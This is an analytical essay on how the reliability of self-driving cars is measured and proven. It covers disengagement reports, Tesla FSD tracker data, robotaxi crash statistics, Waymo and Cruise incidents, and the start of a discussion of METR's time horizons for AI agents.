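Companies decide which exits from autonomous driving to report. Waymo said in its 2016 report, quoted in Electronic Design, that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that the vast majority of these exits were routine. The following year it reported 63. If the true total that year was 5,000, classing another 50 (1%) as safety-related would have raised the reported number to 113 and reduced the average distance between reported disengagements from 5,596 miles to 3,120. A news article on the 2018 reports, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, warned that companies had "a lot of leeway" and that the figures could mislead.

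A company's disengagement rate depends as much on where it tests as on how it defines a disengagement. Cruise and Zoox tested in the dense traffic of San Francisco, which probably explains part of Zoox's high rate. Hong and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they had no data on speed or on whether a car was on a motorway or a busy street. If a company moves its cars to harder routes as soon as they drive well on easier ones, which is a sensible way to find faults, its failure rate can stay flat for years while the cars improve.

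A careful safety driver takes over whenever the car might be about to make a mistake, and some of those mistakes would never have happened. Suppose a car's real failures fall from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000, while its driver takes over needlessly once every 20,000 miles throughout. The reported distance between takeovers rises from about 6,700 miles to 16,700, so a tenfold improvement appears as a factor of 2.5. As the car improves, needless takeovers make up a larger share of the count. The count can also be too low, since it misses any dangerous moment in which the driver didn't take over, as Pan and colleagues point out.

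The removal of mature cars from the reports probably distorts the later years' figures the most. For example, a company might drive a million miles on familiar streets with one disengagement per 20,000 miles, and another million in a new city with one per 2,000. It would report 550 disengagements, or about one per 3,600 miles. If it then moved the cars on the familiar streets to a deployment permit, its next report would show one per 2,000 miles, although no car had become worse.

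Nuro, which makes self-driving software, may be an example of this. Its distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, so its failure rate roughly tripled, which is a loss of half a nine on a growth curve. In 2025 Nuro was also moving from small delivery vehicles to a robotaxi it was developing with Lucid and Uber. The new vehicle and new routes could explain the whole fall, but so could worse software, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

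Industry-wide averages are hard to compare between 2023 and 2025 because the mix of companies, cars and streets changed so much. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* covers the year to November 2023. The total fell to just over 4 million miles the following year, and California DMV noted that nine companies had stopped testing and left the programme. By November 2025, the annual total was back above 9 million.

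### The case for keeping the reports, and their replacement

The companies disliked the measure almost from the start. With its 2017 results, Waymo said the reports no longer reflected its testing programme as a whole, according to The Robot Report. The DMV says it doesn't intend the reports for comparing companies. When the DMV proposed new rules in 2025, the industry collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. Companies argued that they would have to spend effort logging routine exits, and that other measures were more closely connected with safety.

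Disengagements were the only common public measure of reliability. The DMV made dozens of companies publish failures and mileage under the same legal definition. Hong and colleagues chose disengagements partly for that reason, and partly because it is often hard to tell who was responsible for a collision. Collisions are also much rarer, so a trend takes far longer to show. Despite its faults, the measure showed that Cruise's cars had improved per mile, at least as Cruise counted disengagements, and that the evidence of improvement at Waymo was weaker than its yearly averages suggested.

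California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that replace disengagements with several narrower measures. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies will report a test driver's takeover only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Precautionary and routine takeovers no longer count. The DMV accepted the industry's argument and wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

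Companies will also have to report hard braking during tests, driverless cars that become stuck, crashes, and miles driven. The requirements for mileage and system failures extend to cars under deployment permits, which fills the largest gap in the old reports. The February 2026 announcement of the proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. Staff have much less room for judgement about hard braking because a sensor can measure it.

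The narrower definition of failure leaves more room for judgement. If a working system misjudges a pedestrian and the driver steps in, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017 consisted of 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 16 perception errors, 13 hardware problems, 9 software problems, 5 wrong predictions of what others would do, and one reckless road user. If only the hardware and software problems had counted, Waymo would have reported 22 failures, and its average distance between them would have been 16,000 miles instead of 5,596. The change of definition alone would have looked like almost half a nine of reliability growth, so the old and new figures should not be treated as a single curve.

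California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that some of the rules applied immediately and that others would follow over the coming months, but it gives no date for the switch in reporting. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Police could issue notices for traffic violations by self-driving cars from the same day, according to Inside Global Tech.

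## Tesla's supervised driving system and the claim that every nine costs the same

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route on highways and city streets while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with it in 2025, according to *Article 39*, a Tesla safety case for European regulators. On average, they covered 9 million miles about every two days, as many as California's test cars drive in a year.

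Tesla publishes crash rates for these cars, but they measure the software and driver together, and an alert driver prevents many of the crashes the software would have caused. The best public record of the software's own failures comes from volunteers.

### The owners' tracker

The *FSD Community Tracker* is a website run by a Tesla enthusiast, Elias Martinez. Owners log problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later. Top contributors receive weekly recognition, according to Fortune (2025). The tracker's main measure is miles per critical disengagement, where a critical disengagement is a takeover the driver considered necessary for safety.

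Roth, a blogger who extracted the tracker's underlying data in 2026, found records for only 387 volunteers, who were mostly keen and experienced users in North America rather than a random sample. Volunteers also choose when to switch the system on, and if they avoid roads where it does badly, it looks more reliable than it is. Nervous drivers who take over needlessly make it look less reliable. A constant bias would barely affect the trend, but the bias may have changed because Tesla gave version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars as a free trial. To check for this, Roth left out testers with under 50 miles, and the results barely changed.

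| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | 95% interval | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 48–307 | 121 | 57% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 229–317 | 129 | 74% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 218–670 | 217 | 80% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | see below | 4,109 | 84% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1,552–1,731 | 696 | 83% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 1,580–1,920 | 853 | 65% |

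The figure for version 14.1 comes from a small group of early users, and a single extra critical disengagement could have halved it. Roth calls its margin of error extremely wide but plots it as 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which is too narrow for so few drives, so the other intervals may be unreliable too. Roth also writes that version 14 improved five- to eightfold on version 13, but the table shows about a fourfold improvement.

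The last column, however, shows that drivers of version 14.3 finished fewer drives without touching the controls than drivers of version 12.5 had. Roth traces most of the decline to one faulty build, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors without making critical disengagements more common.

In 2024 Tesla replaced rules written by programmers with an "end-to-end" neural network, which learns to turn camera images directly into driving. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) dates the change to the end of September for highways and much earlier that year for cities. At about the time of the city change, the share of drives in the tracker for which drivers reported a critical disengagement fell from 14% in December 2023 to 4% in February 2024. But the figure had been 5% in March 2023, so the new network mostly reversed a decline in performance during the autumn. On highways,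 the records for version 12.5 mix builds from before and after the switch, which exaggerates the later gain from version 12.5 to version 13.

Averaging January to May of each year smooths out some of this noise. The share of drives with a critical disengagement was about 25% in 2022 (when the data start in February), 7% in 2023, 5.4% in 2024, 5.0% in 2025 and 1.5% in 2026. Most of the improvement therefore came between 2022 and 2023 and between 2025 and 2026.

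### METR's estimate and the versions since

METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In July 2025 it used the tracker to compare driving with other skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* converts distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, with equal miles on each. A car that averages 400 miles between disengagements then averages 10 hours between them. METR multiplies this by ln 2, or about 0.69, to get a time horizon of about 7 hours, the length of drive on which a car that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing.

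On this measure FSD was improving by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Software and mathematics benchmarks were doubling every two to six months. A nine takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings, so at METR's rate each nine of driving reliability takes

3.32 / 0.6 = 5.5 years

Newer versions have exceeded that rate. Version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025, averaged 395 miles per critical disengagement in Roth's data. By the spring of 2026, version 14.3 was averaging 1,750 miles, which is 2.1 doublings in about a year. Nearly all of this gain came with the move from version 13 to version 14, which Electrek described as the first significant update in a year. The intervals for 14.2 and 14.3 overlap, so the tracker shows no clear progress since then.

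Over a longer period, the pace is closer to METR's estimate. Version 10.12.2, from 2022, averaged 128 miles. Between then and May 2025, the distance grew by about 0.5 doublings a year, slightly slower than METR's figure. Including version 14 raises the average to about 0.9 doublings a year, or a nine roughly every three and a half years. Another improvement as large as version 14's would raise the average again, and two years without one would lower it to about 0.6.

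### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade. Karpathy answered that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". After a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, he had thought the technology was very close. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there and said more remained.

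Two or three nines in five years is one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. The tracker's data barely overlap with his time at Tesla, but they put the system at roughly 128 miles per critical disengagement when he left. Two nines earlier the figure would have been 1.3 miles, and three nines earlier about 700 feet. Either is believable for software just starting on city streets. In the four years after he left, Tesla gained about 1.1 nines. If his guess is right, each nine has been taking longer, even though the fleet, and presumably the computing budget, grew much larger. This is mild evidence against his claim, but he was unsure of the number and didn't say what unit it applied to.

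His claim is about work, and the growth law is about exposure. The law's factor of 10^(1/a) per nine amounts to 3.32/a doublings of total exposure. If the total doubles every D years, then

years per nine = 3.32 × D / a

so the pace is steady only while total mileage keeps doubling.

The news article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (October 2026) puts FSD's total at more than 16 billion kilometres, or about 10 billion miles. Suppose a is 1, the most favourable value, and customers add 5 billion miles a year. The next nine needs another 90 billion miles, which takes 18 years, and the one after it takes 180 years. If the total instead doubles every year, each nine takes 3.3 years. The total can't keep doubling indefinitely, because the number of cars and the hours people want to drive them are limited.

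Steady progress over time therefore doesn't show that every nine costs the same. METR's rate of 0.6 doublings a year equals a/D, so the exponent a is 0.6 if Tesla's total mileage was doubling every year and 0.3 if it was doubling every six months. Both values fall within the range that engineers have measured for ordinary machines.

Mileage may not be what limits Tesla, though. At one critical disengagement per 1,750 miles, 2 billion miles produce more than a million, far more than engineers could study one by one. Most of Tesla's effort then probably goes into turning known failures into better software, which is the work Karpathy was talking about.

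The exponent determines whether each nine takes the same effort. With an exponent of 1, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's case, Karpathy's claim is correct if each repair takes about the same effort. With an exponent of 0.5, total repairs grow tenfold with each nine. His claim could still be correct if each round of retraining removed ten times as many faults as the one before, but nobody outside Tesla can check whether that happens.

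### Telling constant work from multiplying work

A graph of failure rate against date can't distinguish the two accounts, because Tesla's spending and mileage grew over the same period. Telling them apart requires a record of effort, such as the engineers' hours and the computing used for each version, alongside the failure rate on a fixed set of roads with a fixed definition of failure. Suppose the first nine took 1,000 engineer-years. If every nine takes the same work, the total reaches 2,000 after the second nine and 3,000 after the third. If each nine multiplies the total by ten, it reaches 10,000 and then 100,000. Even rough records would show which pattern holds if they covered two or three nines. The public tracker covers little more than one nine and doesn't record effort.

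If Tesla kept its staff, computing and annual mileage level for several years, the pace of improvement would also help show whether the work needed to double reliability is constant or multiplies each time. Reliability would keep doubling at the same pace if the work were constant, but each doubling would take longer than the last if it multiplied.

### Robotaxis without monitors

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025. It started with about a dozen cars, and employees accompanied them as safety monitors (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

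The service was still small that autumn. Tesla's own safety report, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, counts 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities. A week later the Texas register listed 970 robotaxis. Nearly half were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week across the country that month.

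Companies must report certain robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 reports in the agency's data as of 24 November 2026. Nineteen crashes happened with monitors aboard and 24 without, the latter all between May and September. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 80,000 miles per crash. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles for the period with monitors.

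The available figures suggest that Tesla's driverless cars crashed less often per mile in the third quarter than before it. Motorhead argues that the crashes have increased faster than the mileage, pointing to a rise from three driverless crashes a month before August to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla said its unsupervised miles grew eightfold in the third quarter, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026), so the total at the end of June was around 250,000. There had been six crashes by then, or one per 42,000 miles. The third quarter had 18 in about 1.75 million miles, or one per 97,000. The difference could be luck. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 7% chance that six or more of the 24 crashes fell in the first eighth of the miles.

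Most of the 43 crashes were minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and that none of the crashes happened on a highway. The software wasn't at fault in most of the earlier crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

A remote operator was driving in five of the crashes, three of which happened after Tesla began removing the monitors. These operators usually took control because the car had stopped or couldn't proceed. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often they step in, so there is no figure for the driverless cars comparable to miles between disengagements.

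Tesla reports that its driverless cars injured nobody, but it counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from September 2026 about a robotaxi in Dallas that hit a pothole at about 29 mph. A rider claimed to have sought medical care afterward. Tesla also reports no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, but it estimates that human drivers would have had only 0.52 such collisions over the same distance, so a count of zero is very weak evidence that its cars are safer.

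The cars also have not yet driven in many of the conditions in which customers use FSD. Tesla planned to add faster roads, more kinds of weather and round-the-clock service during the rest of 2026. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, though he thought regulation could become the main one in the first half of 2027.

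## Waymo and Cruise without a safety driver: proving and paying for safety

Tesla's driverless cars had covered about 3 million miles by October 2026, while Waymo's had covered 271 million by the end of June. Even Waymo's distance is barely enough to compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. Engineers can use minor failures as well as serious ones to make a car safer, but to show that it rarely kills anyone, they have to count how far it drives between deaths, and the rarer the deaths, the further it has to drive.

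### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and it completes n trials without failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1−p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an agent that completes 300 independent tasks without a failure has a failure rate below about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence.

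Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to go 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, does the same calculation with a rounder death rate and gets about 300 million miles.

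Any death during the test raises the number of miles required, even if another driver caused it. The requirement rises to 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) reproduces a mailing-list objection from Derek Jones, a software engineer, who asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would finish in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's in London, replied that Kalra was asking how to justify putting that many cars on the road in the first place.

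A safe car can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without a death. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) weigh the chance that a safe car fails (the producer's risk) against the chance that an unsafe one passes (the consumer's risk). They use California's disengagement reports to choose how many cars to test, for how long, and how many failures to allow.

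Each additional nine of reliability takes exactly ten times as many failure-free miles to demonstrate, however good the engineers are. Engineers learn mostly from takeovers, near misses and minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths, so a car can become safe long before anyone can show that it is. If they could learn only from deaths, improving the car would usually take even more miles than demonstrating the improvement.

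### Evidence from before the test

Aviation faced this problem first. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software that may fail only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single machine would have to run for 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failing to show this, and a thousand machines would have to run for 342 years. They found that neither reliability growth models nor running several separately written programs side by side avoids the need for this much testing. The programs' combined failure rate is low only if they fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

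Strigini and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but they framed it as a question of how far evidence should change someone's beliefs. Suppose we know nothing about a machine and treat every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another s hours is

t/(t + s)

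After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. To be confident about the billion hours, we would need to have been nearly that confident before the test began.

Engineers know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Strigini and his colleagues later reworked Kalra's problem to allow for this. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their car is ten times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance that it is three times as dangerous. Each mile without a death makes the first possibility more likely. After 24 million such miles, their confidence in it should be 95%, and after 76 million it should be 99%. But if the bad possibility is a car only 20% more dangerous than a human, reaching those levels takes 62 million and 200 million miles. Prior evidence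 reduces the miles needed, but someone has to justify the 90%, because if that figure is too high, a dangerous car could be judged safe.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulation matches real driving.

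All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same while its safety is being measured, but engineers need to keep changing it to make it safer. Waymo combines all its software versions in one total, so its record is an average across past versions of the car.

Waiting for proof can itself lead to harm. A second RAND study modelled the introduction of self-driving cars and found that releasing them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they were much safer. Strigini points out that early release raises an ethical question, because it can transfer risk from future road users to present ones.

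### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes the human crash rate from police reports and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash of a given severity regardless of fault. Over 271.3 million miles, the results were:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
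|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals include random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

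Waymo's cars averaged 90 million miles between serious crashes, compared with 4.7 million for human drivers, a difference of 1.3 nines. For crashes with any reported injury, the difference is smaller, about three-quarters of a nine, perhaps partly because Waymo's software has little control over many of the crashes that remain. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), 82 of Waymo's 186 reported crashes in Los Angeles County that year happened while the Waymo car was stopped.

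Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because it assumes that people don't report 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this correction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of these police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. The reduction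 in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that the federal data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

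Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars carrying expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims are some evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, done with Waymo's collaboration, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. Koopman's complaint in Infobae is harder to answer. He thinks that summaries of crash rates can work as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

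Waymo's page also has enough data for a rough estimate of reliability growth. A worked example there uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The next 200 million miles brought about 46 more, so the rate fell by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. The fall is too large to attribute to chance, and the human benchmark barely changed. Fitting Duane's power law to the two totals gives a growth exponent of 0.36, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.55. That is almost exactly the average for military systems. The exponent rises to nearly 0.6 if the fit includes the roughly 20 million miles Waymo drove, mostly with safety drivers, before it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

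One more nine would then require total mileage to grow about 60-fold to 600-fold (six to nine doublings). Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so this would take at least 80 years if the fleet stopped growing. The estimate may understate the software's improvement, since crashes caused by other drivers hide part of it. Changes in Waymo's routes could bias the estimate in either direction. The rate of injury crashes of any kind has shown less sign of improvement. An early study of 7.1 million miles found a rate 80% below the human one, close to today's 82%, but the study probably included only about five such crashes.

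### What the record says about deaths

Human drivers in the United States have killed between 1.1 and 1.4 people per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would kill three or four people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This estimate is approximate because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

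Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) describes three fatal collisions in which Waymo's cars were involved but apparently not at fault. In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco ran into stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, fell into the road, and died after another car struck him. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. Only the first two collisions fall within the 271.3 million miles.

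Two deaths where we would expect three or four is weak evidence about how safe Waymo's cars are. Drivers with the ordinary human death rate would do at least as well between 27% and 42% of the time, and the true rate for Waymo's cars could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. This uncertainty is why Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. To show that its cars are no worse than Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark, Waymo would need to reach 578 million miles without another death, or 711 million if the Dallas death counts.

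We could instead count only deaths Waymo's cars caused. There are apparently none, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. But then the human rate should also count only deaths the driver in question caused, and that rate is lower than 1.1.

We also can't assume that deaths have fallen by 95% just because serious crashes have. The two fatal crashes are probably among the three serious ones in the table. If deaths had fallen by 95% too, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would have been only about 2%. The numbers are tiny, but a smaller reduction in deaths is plausible because a stationary car can do little to avoid a fatal crash that someone else causes.

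### Making the remaining failures harmless

A driverless car doesn't have to handle every situation if it can fail without hurting anyone. If it gets into difficulty once every L miles, and some fallback deals safely with a fraction c of those cases, harmful failures occur at a rate of

(1−c)/L

If a car gets stuck every 1,000 miles and its fallback works 99.9% of the time, it has a harmful failure once per million miles. The fallback makes harmful failures 1,000 times rarer without any improvement in the driving software.

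Companies first keep their cars away from conditions the cars handle badly. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and for years Waymo kept paying passengers off freeways. When a car still meets something it can't handle, it can stop, preferably at the side of the road. It can also contact remote staff for help. Waymo's remote assistance staff see the view from the car and answer questions about it, such as which lane is open, while the software generally keeps control. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely.

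Each of these protections can fail. A car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't stop or request help. Too many cars may request help at once. Stopping, or moving to a place to stop, can itself be dangerous.

#### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for one and then drove past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo had driven at most 21 million miles in Austin, so the failure happened there at least once every 1.1 million miles. A million-mile test would have had up to a 40% chance of missing it. Crash statistics don't include this failure unless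 a car hits someone.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. Federal regulators found that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and in November 2026 they began examining whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which would mean that fixing a known fault took more than one attempt.

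Closed freeway lanes were also a recurring problem. The Arizona news article *Data* reports that Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars drove into closed lanes. Waymo restricted where its cars could go on 6 November, but three more drove into closed lanes three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Nobody was hurt. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company halted freeway service in the rest of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall that followed covered all 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. At that point Waymo still had no permanent fix and was avoiding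 the failure by keeping its cars off freeways.

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo had stopped for an officer, but passing vehicles then hid him from view. When they cleared, the car drove on without his permission and collided with another vehicle, because its software had recognised his signal but hadn't retained it.

#### The San Francisco power cut

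On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and by its own count they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to check what they had detected. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service in the city. It later updated the software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross with less delay.

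The problem would be hard to find with a small fleet. Suppose each car requests help once an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. A thousand cars then need 17 people to answer them. If a power cut makes every car request help once every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. A ten-car test would need only two people even during the power cut. The formula (1−c)/L treats c as fixed, but here c fell when the cars needed help most.

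### How one crash ended Cruise's robotaxis

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, its usual way of making a crash scene safer. She was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

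Many human drivers would also have failed to avoid the first impact, but a person would probably have known that someone was under the car. In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. No one could have foreseen a failure this rare from California's disengagement reports, in which Cruise had looked nearly as good as Waymo by 2020.

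Cruise's handling of the aftermath did at least as much damage. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The department said Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had shown the full video, but its own lawyers later found that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Within days the company stopped driverless service across the country. It recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors cut Cruise's funding, and in December 2024 it gave up on the robotaxi business.

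Cruise could update its software within weeks but could not quickly restore regulators' trust. Without permits, it had few ways to gather the driverless miles that might have helped.

### What the money bought

GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise between 2016 and 2024. Waymo raised about $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, for a total of roughly $27 billion. Part of that came from its parent company, Alphabet, and the total excludes what Google spent on the project in its first decade.

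Dividing these sums by the number of nines doesn't give a reliable cost per nine. Cruise's distance between disengagements improved by about 2.7 nines from 2016 to 2020, which would put each nine at $3.7 billion. But GM spent much of the money after 2020, when Cruise was removing its safety drivers and expanding to new cities, and no single measure of failure covers both periods. The money also paid for cars, depots, maps and remote staff, which a company needs even if its software never improves. Some of the early spending also made later nines cheaper, since a simulator that engineers build to get from 90% to 99% also helps them get to 99.9%. Most of Waymo's $16 billion is probably for expansion, and Waymo may not have spent it yet.

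The cost of proving safety is easier to estimate. If a driverless mile costs $2 to run, 275 million miles cost $550 million, a small fraction of what either company's backers invested. While the cars still have safety drivers, the company pays for nearly all of those miles itself. Once the cars can carry passengers without one, fares cover part of the cost. By September 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae.

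## METR's time horizons: from 50% to 99% success

Language-model agents have no public failure record like Waymo's. The closest substitute is a series of tests by METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure METR uses, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

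Few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, so estimating the 99% horizon means extending a curve beyond the data. Three curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17.

### From test runs to a curve

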